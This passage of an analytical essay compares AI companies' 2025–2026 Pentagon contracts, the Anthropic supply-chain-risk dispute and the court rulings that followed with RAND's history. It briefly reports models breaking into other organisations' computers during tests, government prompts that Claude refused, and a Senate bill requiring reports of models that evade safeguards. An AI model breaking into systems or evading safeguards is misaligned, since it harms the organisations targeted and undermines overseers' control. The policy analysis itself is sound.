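In the part of the 2025 agreements most like RAND's work, the companies were to provide "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", which means predicting what dangers new AI models might bring and imagining how someone might use them. According to the contracts, frontier companies have "advanced risk forecasting tradecraft" and can help the department "avoid strategic surprise".

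RAND's 1951 study of the hydrogen bomb was a similar forecast, but Ernst Plesset proposed it himself, whereas the Pentagon ordered its AI forecasts in advance. At least for this task, then, the AI companies were closer than Plesset to having a client who set the problem.

The companies also had an interest that Plesset lacked, because they sell the technology whose risks they were to forecast. The 2025 agreements made them both manufacturer and adviser, as Douglas Aircraft had been until RAND left it, partly because of Douglas's conflict of interest.

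In its announcement of the award, Anthropic listed three kinds of work, one of which was using its "advanced risk forecasting capabilities" to help defense experts anticipate and reduce "potential adversarial uses of AI". The contracts covered a broader category, risks from future models in general. That would include a model that deceives its operators, even if no adversary was involved.

The Intercept doesn't report who did the forecasting, or whether the companies delivered any. Safety researchers would be a natural choice, since forecasting dangerous abilities is a large part of their work at these companies. But the contracts assigned the tabletop exercises to engineers and policy experts, and a policy employee could have compiled a forecast from published test results. The clause therefore shows that the Pentagon bought something close to AI safety research from companies that employ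 AI safety researchers, but not that those researchers worked for the Pentagon.

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that independent assessors, not the companies, should assess the risks of the companies' products. She called it a conflict of interest for companies to report on those risks themselves, and a "subversion of democratic processes" for them to settle questions of life and death. In her view, their forecasts so far have rested on little evidence and have stressed risks that suit the companies, such as an arms race or human extinction. The AI Now Institute republished her objection.

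Khlaaf is right about the conflict of interest, which resembles the Air Force's during the missile gap. A company that warns the Pentagon about Chinese progress also sells the remedy. She also cited incidents in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers during tests, and asked whether such companies were fit to build safeguards. But these incidents are also evidence that models can do serious harm on their own initiative, which weakens her case for classing that risk as speculative. The companies' safety researchers had been warning about it.

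Independent forecasters would also need access to unreleased models through arrangements like METR's, perhaps with the government paying and the company unable to refuse.

Government testers could have checked the companies' forecasts, but in July 2025 Khlaaf complained that the Pentagon was neglecting its own tests. In comments reprinted by the AI Now Institute, she said proper testing and risk assessment usually took much longer than the four awards allowed. The department had recently halved its office for operational testing. Khlaaf accepted that some experimental projects could skip such tests, but not projects that the Pentagon described as addressing "critical national security challenges". She gave the example of xAI's Grok, which had recently generated praise for Adolf Hitler after its developers changed its instructions. If a developer could change a model's output so easily, she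 argued, an adversary might too.

Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once ran the Pentagon's AI centre, had a milder complaint. When asked about testing, the Pentagon had answered only with a phrase about "risk management practices". Shanahan told DefenseScoop that officials should have said they would work with the four companies to understand how they tested their models. He thought officials owed the public an explanation, even if they had to leave out sensitive details. A department with fewer testers of its own has to rely more on what its suppliers tell it, which makes the conflict of interest in the forecasts more serious.

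### How much a company would lose

RAND's critics assumed that whoever paid for most of its work had power over it. If the Pentagon had paid Anthropic the full $200 million in equal parts over two years, the company would have received $25 million a quarter. Anthropic's revenue was $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025, when its agreement began, according to a securities filing the company made a year later. The Pentagon's share would have been about 1.8 percent.

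The Pentagon committed far less. At the time of the award, it obligated (legally set aside) $1,999,998 for Anthropic, according to the Department of War's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025). Spread over eight quarters, that is about $250,000 per quarter, or less than 0.02 percent of Anthropic's revenue in that first quarter. It obligated the same amount to Google and to AIQ Phase LLC, which was apparently acting on xAI's behalf.

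OpenAI also started with just under $2 million. By the end of March 2026, the Pentagon had extended the company's agreement by a year and increased the funding by one dollar, according to HigherGov, a database of government contracts. Breaking Defense calculated that the full $200 million would equal 2 percent of OpenAI's annual revenue of $10 billion. Spread over two years, it would equal 1 percent of revenue each year.

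RAND got most of its income from the Air Force in the 1950s, though an exact share is hard to give. Even if the Air Force had supplied only half of RAND's income, that share would have been about 28 times as large as the full Pentagon payment's share of Anthropic's income. Collbohm could threaten to close RAND in 1962 partly because little of it might have remained without the Air Force. Anthropic could have lost the whole agreement and made up the money with a few days' growth in its other sales. Poulson, in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*, cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic's projected yearly revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $19 billion in March 2026. The full payment would be about 0.5 percent of the higher figure.

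These sums leave out some military business, such as sales through Palantir and the cloud companies. Poulson also found that US Cyber Command had a separate $3.5 million contract with OpenAI for training on its AI platform. That is 75 percent more than the obligation under the $200 million agreement, but hardly anyone had noticed it. The government doesn't have to list agreements of this kind on its main spending website, and Poulson reports that other public records have become harder to search. The government has also redacted work added in later versions of the prototype agreements. The true military share is therefore probably larger than the published obligations suggest, but it would have to be far larger to approach RAND's.

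A small customer can still influence a company that hopes to sell it more. OpenAI used its award to launch a government programme, which Breaking Defense took as a sign that OpenAI expected more contracts. Employees who work on that programme may depend on the Pentagon for their jobs even if the company doesn't depend on it. An alignment researcher whose salary comes from general revenue has much less to lose if the Pentagon stops buying. Governments can also put pressure on companies by means other than money, as happened when Anthropic renegotiated its agreement in 2026.

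### Models that seldom refuse

Companies train their models to refuse some requests. The consumer version of ChatGPT, for example, refuses to help choose targets for drone strikes. Refusals can be a nuisance to a military customer even in routine work, since a model may refuse to summarize captured bomb-making notes for an analyst.

In *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, The Intercept reported that a released document, an updated version of OpenAI's agreement numbered P00003, required OpenAI, among other things, to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models". The document defined these as models that are "designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates". A separate document, signed by both sides on February 6, 2026, indicated that OpenAI had accepted an expanded version of P00003 that day.

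OpenAI denied agreeing to this. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the document appeared to be an earlier draft that the department had proposed. "We rejected that language", he said, adding that the department then agreed to remove it. The Intercept, which is suing OpenAI over the use of its articles in training, had asked the government for final contracts only, and none of the documents it received was marked "draft".

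A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that the document was the signed contract. Within hours, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the Pentagon needed time to look into it. Trevor Tiedeman, a Pentagon official, suggested there might be "some stray voltage or wires crossing", promised a full explanation and then stopped replying. Days later the lawyer said the document was not the final version and the correct one would follow at some point. Another Pentagon spokesperson said the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI".

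Nobody disputes that the Pentagon asked for such models, since OpenAI says it turned the request down. It is less clear whether OpenAI ever accepted the wording. The February 6 signature and the lawyer's first answer are evidence that it did. But lawyers do sometimes send out the wrong version of a contract, and both parties now deny the clause on the record, which would be foolish if a court might soon release the signed text. The Pentagon's denial covers only contracts now in force, while OpenAI says it never agreed to such language.

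In late February 2026 Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that if a model refused a task, the government would not force the company to make it comply, according to Fortune (2026). He also said that OpenAI would build its own layers of safeguards and keep its models in the cloud rather than on aircraft or drones. This fits OpenAI's version of events but doesn't settle the matter, because a promise to respect a model's refusals has little effect if the company has trained the model to refuse almost nothing.

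Khlaaf thought that "minimal refusal" probably meant few or no safeguards. It could also mean the fewest refusals compatible with the law and OpenAI's own limits, but the document didn't list the requests the Pentagon had in mind. She was equally worried that private companies were setting limits in war that states are supposed to set. These worries conflict, because removing the safeguards lets the military do as it likes within the law, while keeping them means a private firm restricts what an elected government's forces may do.

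The clause would have mattered more to safety researchers than the money involved. Deciding what a model should refuse, and testing whether it does, is ordinary safety work at an AI company. Under the disputed wording, a military customer would have set the goal of that work as minimizing refusals. The amendment that OpenAI signed on February 27 has a section under the same heading, on testing, evaluating and refining its mission models, but the government redacted all of the section's text.

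## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, 2026

An AI company can limit what soldiers do with its model by training the model to refuse certain requests or by forbidding certain uses in the contract. The Pentagon set out to remove the contractual limits on January 9, 2026, when Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered officials to put the words "any lawful use" into every department contract for AI services.

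The order was part of a new AI strategy. According to *Pentagon Releases Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Lee, Barna and colleagues, 2026), the department now used "responsible AI" to mean systems free of ideological tuning, with no limits on use beyond those in statutes. The department also wanted to get new models within 30 days of their public release and to spend less time evaluating and certifying them. In a speech on January 12, Hegseth said the department would not use AI models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

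Anthropic had been resisting this demand since the previous autumn. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the history, mostly from undisputed facts, in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The company and the Pentagon were discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform for its own staff, when the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions. Anthropic gave up most of them. By January its terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, well beyond the exceptions it had announced in 2024. It insisted on keeping two limits, a ban on mass surveillance of Americans and a ban on lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system picks a target and attacks it without a human decision.

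Dario Amodei defended these limits in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He wrote that Claude was not yet reliable enough to fight autonomously, given how grave a mistake could be. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. In an email of January 15, he said the proposals came from "our understanding of how these particular models behave", and that Anthropic was not second-guessing the Pentagon's operational expertise.

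Anthropic's limit on weapons rested partly on a finding that Claude was not reliable enough to be safe, so a more reliable model might one day make the limit unnecessary. Tests of Claude could not settle whether to limit surveillance, because that was mainly a judgment about law and liberty.

Both limits were written terms that Anthropic could not enforce in practice. National-security users had their own version of Claude, and Anthropic could not see what they typed into it, change it once it was running, or shut it down. If an officer had broken the terms, the company would probably not have found out.

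### The deadline

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a finding that a supplier endangers national security, and cut it off from the department and its partners. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without the limits. It is hard to see why the government would compel a company to supply a product that it considered a security risk.

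Amodei replied publicly on February 26 that the company could not "in good conscience" agree. He accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation.

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He announced the designation and barred every military contractor, supplier and partner from doing any business with the company.

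Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3. He relied on a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during an operation. The memo also said the company had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Michael later said that at a meeting in December, Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to a limit. If his account is right, the Pentagon had reason to worry, because it might have had to call a supplier during an attack. Yet on the morning of March 4, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

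### What OpenAI obtained

OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified work on February 27, hours after Sam Altman publicly backed Anthropic (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance*). Altman called the deal "definitely rushed", according to The Intercept.

The contract lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's system "for all lawful purposes", which Anthropic had refused to allow, but adds conditions. OpenAI says these conditions maintain limits on mass domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores.

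The condition on weapons is weaker than what Anthropic wanted. It bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". OpenAI says the contract refers to the rules as they stand today, so the Pentagon can't loosen the limit by rewriting a policy. The published wording only partly supports this, because it gives a date for the directive on testing autonomous weapons (January 25, 2023) but none for the "Department policy" that determines when a human must be in control.

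OpenAI relies more on keeping the model in the cloud, since it says fully autonomous weapons would need a model installed on the device. This is an obstacle to such weapons, because a drone that loses its connection also loses the model. But a prohibition would have lasted longer, because the next contract or generation of equipment can remove a technical obstacle.

OpenAI did better on surveillance, but only on its second attempt. The first version barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology pointed out to Nolan that agencies can lawfully buy people's data from brokers. An AI system could combine records of location, finances and searches into a detailed picture of a person's life, and do this for millions of people. On March 2 OpenAI announced new language that prohibits deliberate surveillance of Americans, including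 with "commercially acquired" personal information. It also said the department had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, including the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement.

This closed most of the gap that Jain described. It still covers only intentional surveillance, so it may not protect Americans whose messages an agency collects while spying on foreigners. Even so, within days of punishing Anthropic for insisting on a limit on domestic surveillance, the Pentagon agreed to a fairly similar limit with OpenAI.

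OpenAI claims that its agreement has more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. The claim is strongest on enforcement, because OpenAI can run classifiers to check whether users are crossing its limits, whereas Anthropic had only the user's promise. But a company can enforce limits on classified work only if some of its staff can see enough of that work to judge it. OpenAI has promised to keep cleared safety researchers involved, which would meet this need but may also bring them closer to military operations than Anthropic's arrangement brought Anthropic's researchers.

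### What employees did

Some OpenAI staff wanted to know what their company had signed. Noam Brown, a well-known researcher there, wrote on social media that the head of national-security partnerships had told him the contract did not cover work under Title 50, the part of American law that governs most of what the CIA and the NSA do. OpenAI then announced on March 2 that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies were excluded. Questions from employees may have contributed to this, but many outside researchers and policy experts were criticising the deal at the same time, and OpenAI said only that the new language was meant to make its principles clearer.

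A group of employees from Anthropic's competitors OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting the company on March 13, in their personal capacities, and filed again in April, according to the docket in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In the California case, 38 employees of major AI companies argued that the government's actions would "chill open deliberation" among the people best placed to understand how someone might misuse the technology catastrophically.

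Judge Lin cited the 38 employees' brief when she found that the punishment would discourage people from speaking. The government had not disputed this, so the brief probably did not decide anything. The brief could not have restored Anthropic's contract either, since Lin expressly left the Pentagon free to choose its suppliers. OpenAI also told the government that it opposed the designation, and asked for every AI company to have the same terms OpenAI had received.

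The briefs show that some people in the industry were willing to publicly oppose an important customer of their employers. Lin describes the 38 only as people who work on AI technology, so it isn't clear how many do safety research.

### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two statutes, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief, and the challenge to each designation went to a different court. Section 3252 of Title 10, the law at issue in California, concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national-security system. Section 4713 of Title 41 is broader, covering the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or otherwise manipulate it to disrupt its use. Only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, can review an exclusion under that section.

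Anthropic sued in both courts on March 9. Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on March 26 and ruled for the company on nearly all its claims on August 27. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, had given it no chance to respond before punishing it, and had gone beyond what the statute allowed. By then the government had largely given up its claim that Anthropic had a back door into Claude. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, but argued that it could no longer trust the company. Lin noted that the Pentagon had relied on Claude for two years with the limits in place, and had granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

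She also doubted that officials believed their own warnings. In April, while the case was going on, senior White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on Claude Mythos. News reports that month said the NSA, which is part of the department that had called Anthropic a threat, had begun using the model.

The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the government from the start. On April 8 it refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing the military's AI supply during a war. On September 25, two of the three judges ruled for the Pentagon in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

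Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that the department had "ample support" for seeing a risk. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude that had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. At least one of these cases arose because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version, which refused some of its prompts. Lin found no sign that the agency suspected malice or was unhappy with how Anthropic fixed the problem.

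Katsas also cited a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed the use of Claude in an operation abroad. According to the record in California, an Anthropic executive had asked a software vendor about the operation, and Amodei later confirmed that the company did not object. Michael's declaration did not make clear what had worried the executive. It could have been the morality of the operation or simply whether Claude could do the job, which a safety researcher would naturally ask.

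The courts disagreed most directly about motive. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes Katsas, who pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years while the Pentagon gave it contracts, and that the department acted only when the company refused a term the department considered essential. Lin answered the same argument by noting that the restrictions were just as old, and that nobody had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the press reported the dispute.

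The timing doesn't show whether the Pentagon was reacting to Anthropic's refusal or to the publicity, because the two came together. Michael's memo suggests that it was reacting to both. He wrote that the risk had grown when Anthropic insisted on its terms, and had grown further when it behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The ban on all business with contractors suggests that the Pentagon would not have gone as far if Anthropic had refused quietly. A department that only wanted a more reliable supplier had no need to stop a maker of aircraft parts from using Claude in its personnel office.

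At the hearing in May, the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, said there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Katsas worried that the model was unpredictable. Judge Neomi Rao, who joined him, called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But every company's models are unpredictable to some degree, so unpredictability can't explain why the Pentagon excluded only Anthropic's.

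The ruling is awkward for alignment researchers because the majority counted the refusals they train into models as evidence of a security risk. OpenAI also keeps control of its safeguards, so the Pentagon could make a similar claim about OpenAI in a dispute. The precedent is limited because the law requires the department to find that an exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure is reasonably available, and because the court also relied on the contract dispute. A company's managers may still wonder whether a particular refusal is worth the risk.

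Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the statute did not authorise the exclusion, so she did not reach the question of free speech. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling although Congress's own words indicated different threats. The statute's list of dangers begins with sabotage, which suggests that Congress was thinking of hostile acts. But the phrases "any person" and "otherwise manipulate" are broad, and a developer that trains a model to refuse requests shapes how the customer can use it.

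Thayer (2026) makes the case for the government in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He is a fellow at the America First Policy Institute and filed a brief supporting the government in the appeal. He agrees with Lin that the government can't end judicial review by invoking national security. But he thinks she gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when an essential AI supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". That uncertainty is a good reason to choose another supplier, but a weaker reason to stop other companies from dealing with Anthropic.

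Together, the rulings allowed the Pentagon to keep Claude out of its own systems but not to bar contractors from unrelated business with Anthropic. On October 13 Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same panel or the full court. Anthropic argued that the majority had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that the company also warned that American companies now risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case. The full court had reversed rulings that favoured the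 executive in three major cases since 2018.

### How the Pentagon replaced Claude

On May 1, nine weeks after the deadline, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies for classified work. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* lists them as SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. They agreed to provide AI "for lawful operational use" on networks that carry secret and top secret information. Some supply models and others supply computing infrastructure. Michael said it was irresponsible to rely on any one partner, and that the previous one "didn't really want to work with us in the way we wanted".

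The military kept using Claude in the meantime, as Hegseth's six-month transition allowed. In March The Wall Street Journal reported that US Central Command had used it in the bombing of Iran, including for "target identification", according to The Intercept. When Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether Anthropic's tools had played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he didn't know.

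That answer is consistent with the court record, since Anthropic can't read what military users ask. It also shows that a company's product can be used in war without its researchers' involvement. If the Journal is right, officers acted on Claude's output during a war, but nothing in its report suggests that they had consulted an Anthropic safety researcher.

On March 5 the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days, until September 1, to remove Anthropic's products. On September 10 Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The work done through Palantir had moved months earlier. Michael said users there liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found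 xAI's Grok faster than both. He had strong reason to say so, but the department would have had difficulty continuing the migration if the replacements had failed badly.

### The Senate bill

On October 8, Vincent's *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (2026) described a bill from Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat. Their Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act would require large AI contractors to tell the Pentagon who can access a model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine its behavior). Contractors would also have to report any sabotage or unauthorised access, and any case in which a model evaded safeguards or acted without prompting.

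A company would have to tell the Pentagon about the theft of a model's weights within 72 hours of discovering it. It would have to report worrying behavior by a model within seven days of finding that the problem was material. At least every 90 days, it would have to certify that its information was still accurate. The defense secretary would write the detailed rules within 180 days of the bill's passage.

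Banks presents the bill as protection against spies and insiders, while Gillibrand says the Pentagon is deploying powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails". The bill would cover companies with AI deals worth at least $100 million, among other conditions. The 2025 agreements meet that threshold if it applies to their maximum value, but fall far short if it applies only to the money initially set aside.

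Safety researchers would have a strong interest in the details because they are the people most likely to discover that a model evades its safeguards, and under the bill such a discovery could start a seven-day clock. The Pentagon would then resemble a regulator, except that it also runs the models. If a researcher reported that a model disobeys its operators under pressure, the department might withdraw the model from a military headquarters, and a commander would then be acting on the researcher's finding. The researcher would still not fully have a client unless the department also chose what to investigate, which the secretary's rules might or might not allow.

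### What refusal and punishment prove

Anthropic showed that it could refuse the military when it gave up its place on classified networks to keep two limits. This is weak evidence that AI companies don't serve the military, because RAND also turned down Air Force proposals, and nobody doubts that the Air Force was its client. Anthropic had supplied military and intelligence users since 2024, had accepted almost everything they wanted, and kept negotiating after the designation.

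The punishment is better evidence of the Pentagon's power, which did not depend on the small sums it paid Anthropic. The company told the California court that the designation and related restrictions could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, because defense contractors and other customers would leave. Even a $2 billion loss would have been more than a tenth of the yearly revenue projected in March. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company in alarm. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. Lin's injunction limited the immediate damage.

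But a government can punish companies that have never worked for it. Congress wrote the older of the two supply-chain laws with hostile foreign suppliers in mind, and excluding such a supplier doesn't make the Pentagon its client. The Pentagon punished Anthropic over contract terms and, on Lin's reading, for public criticism, rather than for its answer to a question the Pentagon had asked researchers to study.

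Amodei's statement that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons came closest to an unwelcome answer. Hegseth objected to a supplier turning that judgment into a binding rule, but he did not dispute the judgment itself. RAND's analysts never had such a rule. They could tell the Air Force that its bases were vulnerable, and the Air Force could still leave its bombers where they were. If Anthropic had offered its finding as advice and left the decision to commanders, it would have acted more like RAND and might have remained a Pentagon supplier.

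Anthropic was also much easier to replace than RAND, although in February 2026 Claude was the only model on the military's classified systems. RAND was indispensable to the Air Force in 1962, and the Air Force gave in when Frank Collbohm threatened to close it. Amodei instead repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Trump still seems to have feared a sudden withdrawal, since he threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help during the transition.

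Even a threat from Amodei would probably have gained Anthropic only a few months. OpenAI signed with the Pentagon on the day of the deadline, and by September the Pentagon had moved most of its classified work off Claude. By contrast, the Air Force took years to build its own systems analysis after the quarrel of 1962, because it had to find or train people who understood its bases, aircraft and plans as well as RAND's did. Claude's users at the Pentagon needed a capable model, and several other companies already sold one.
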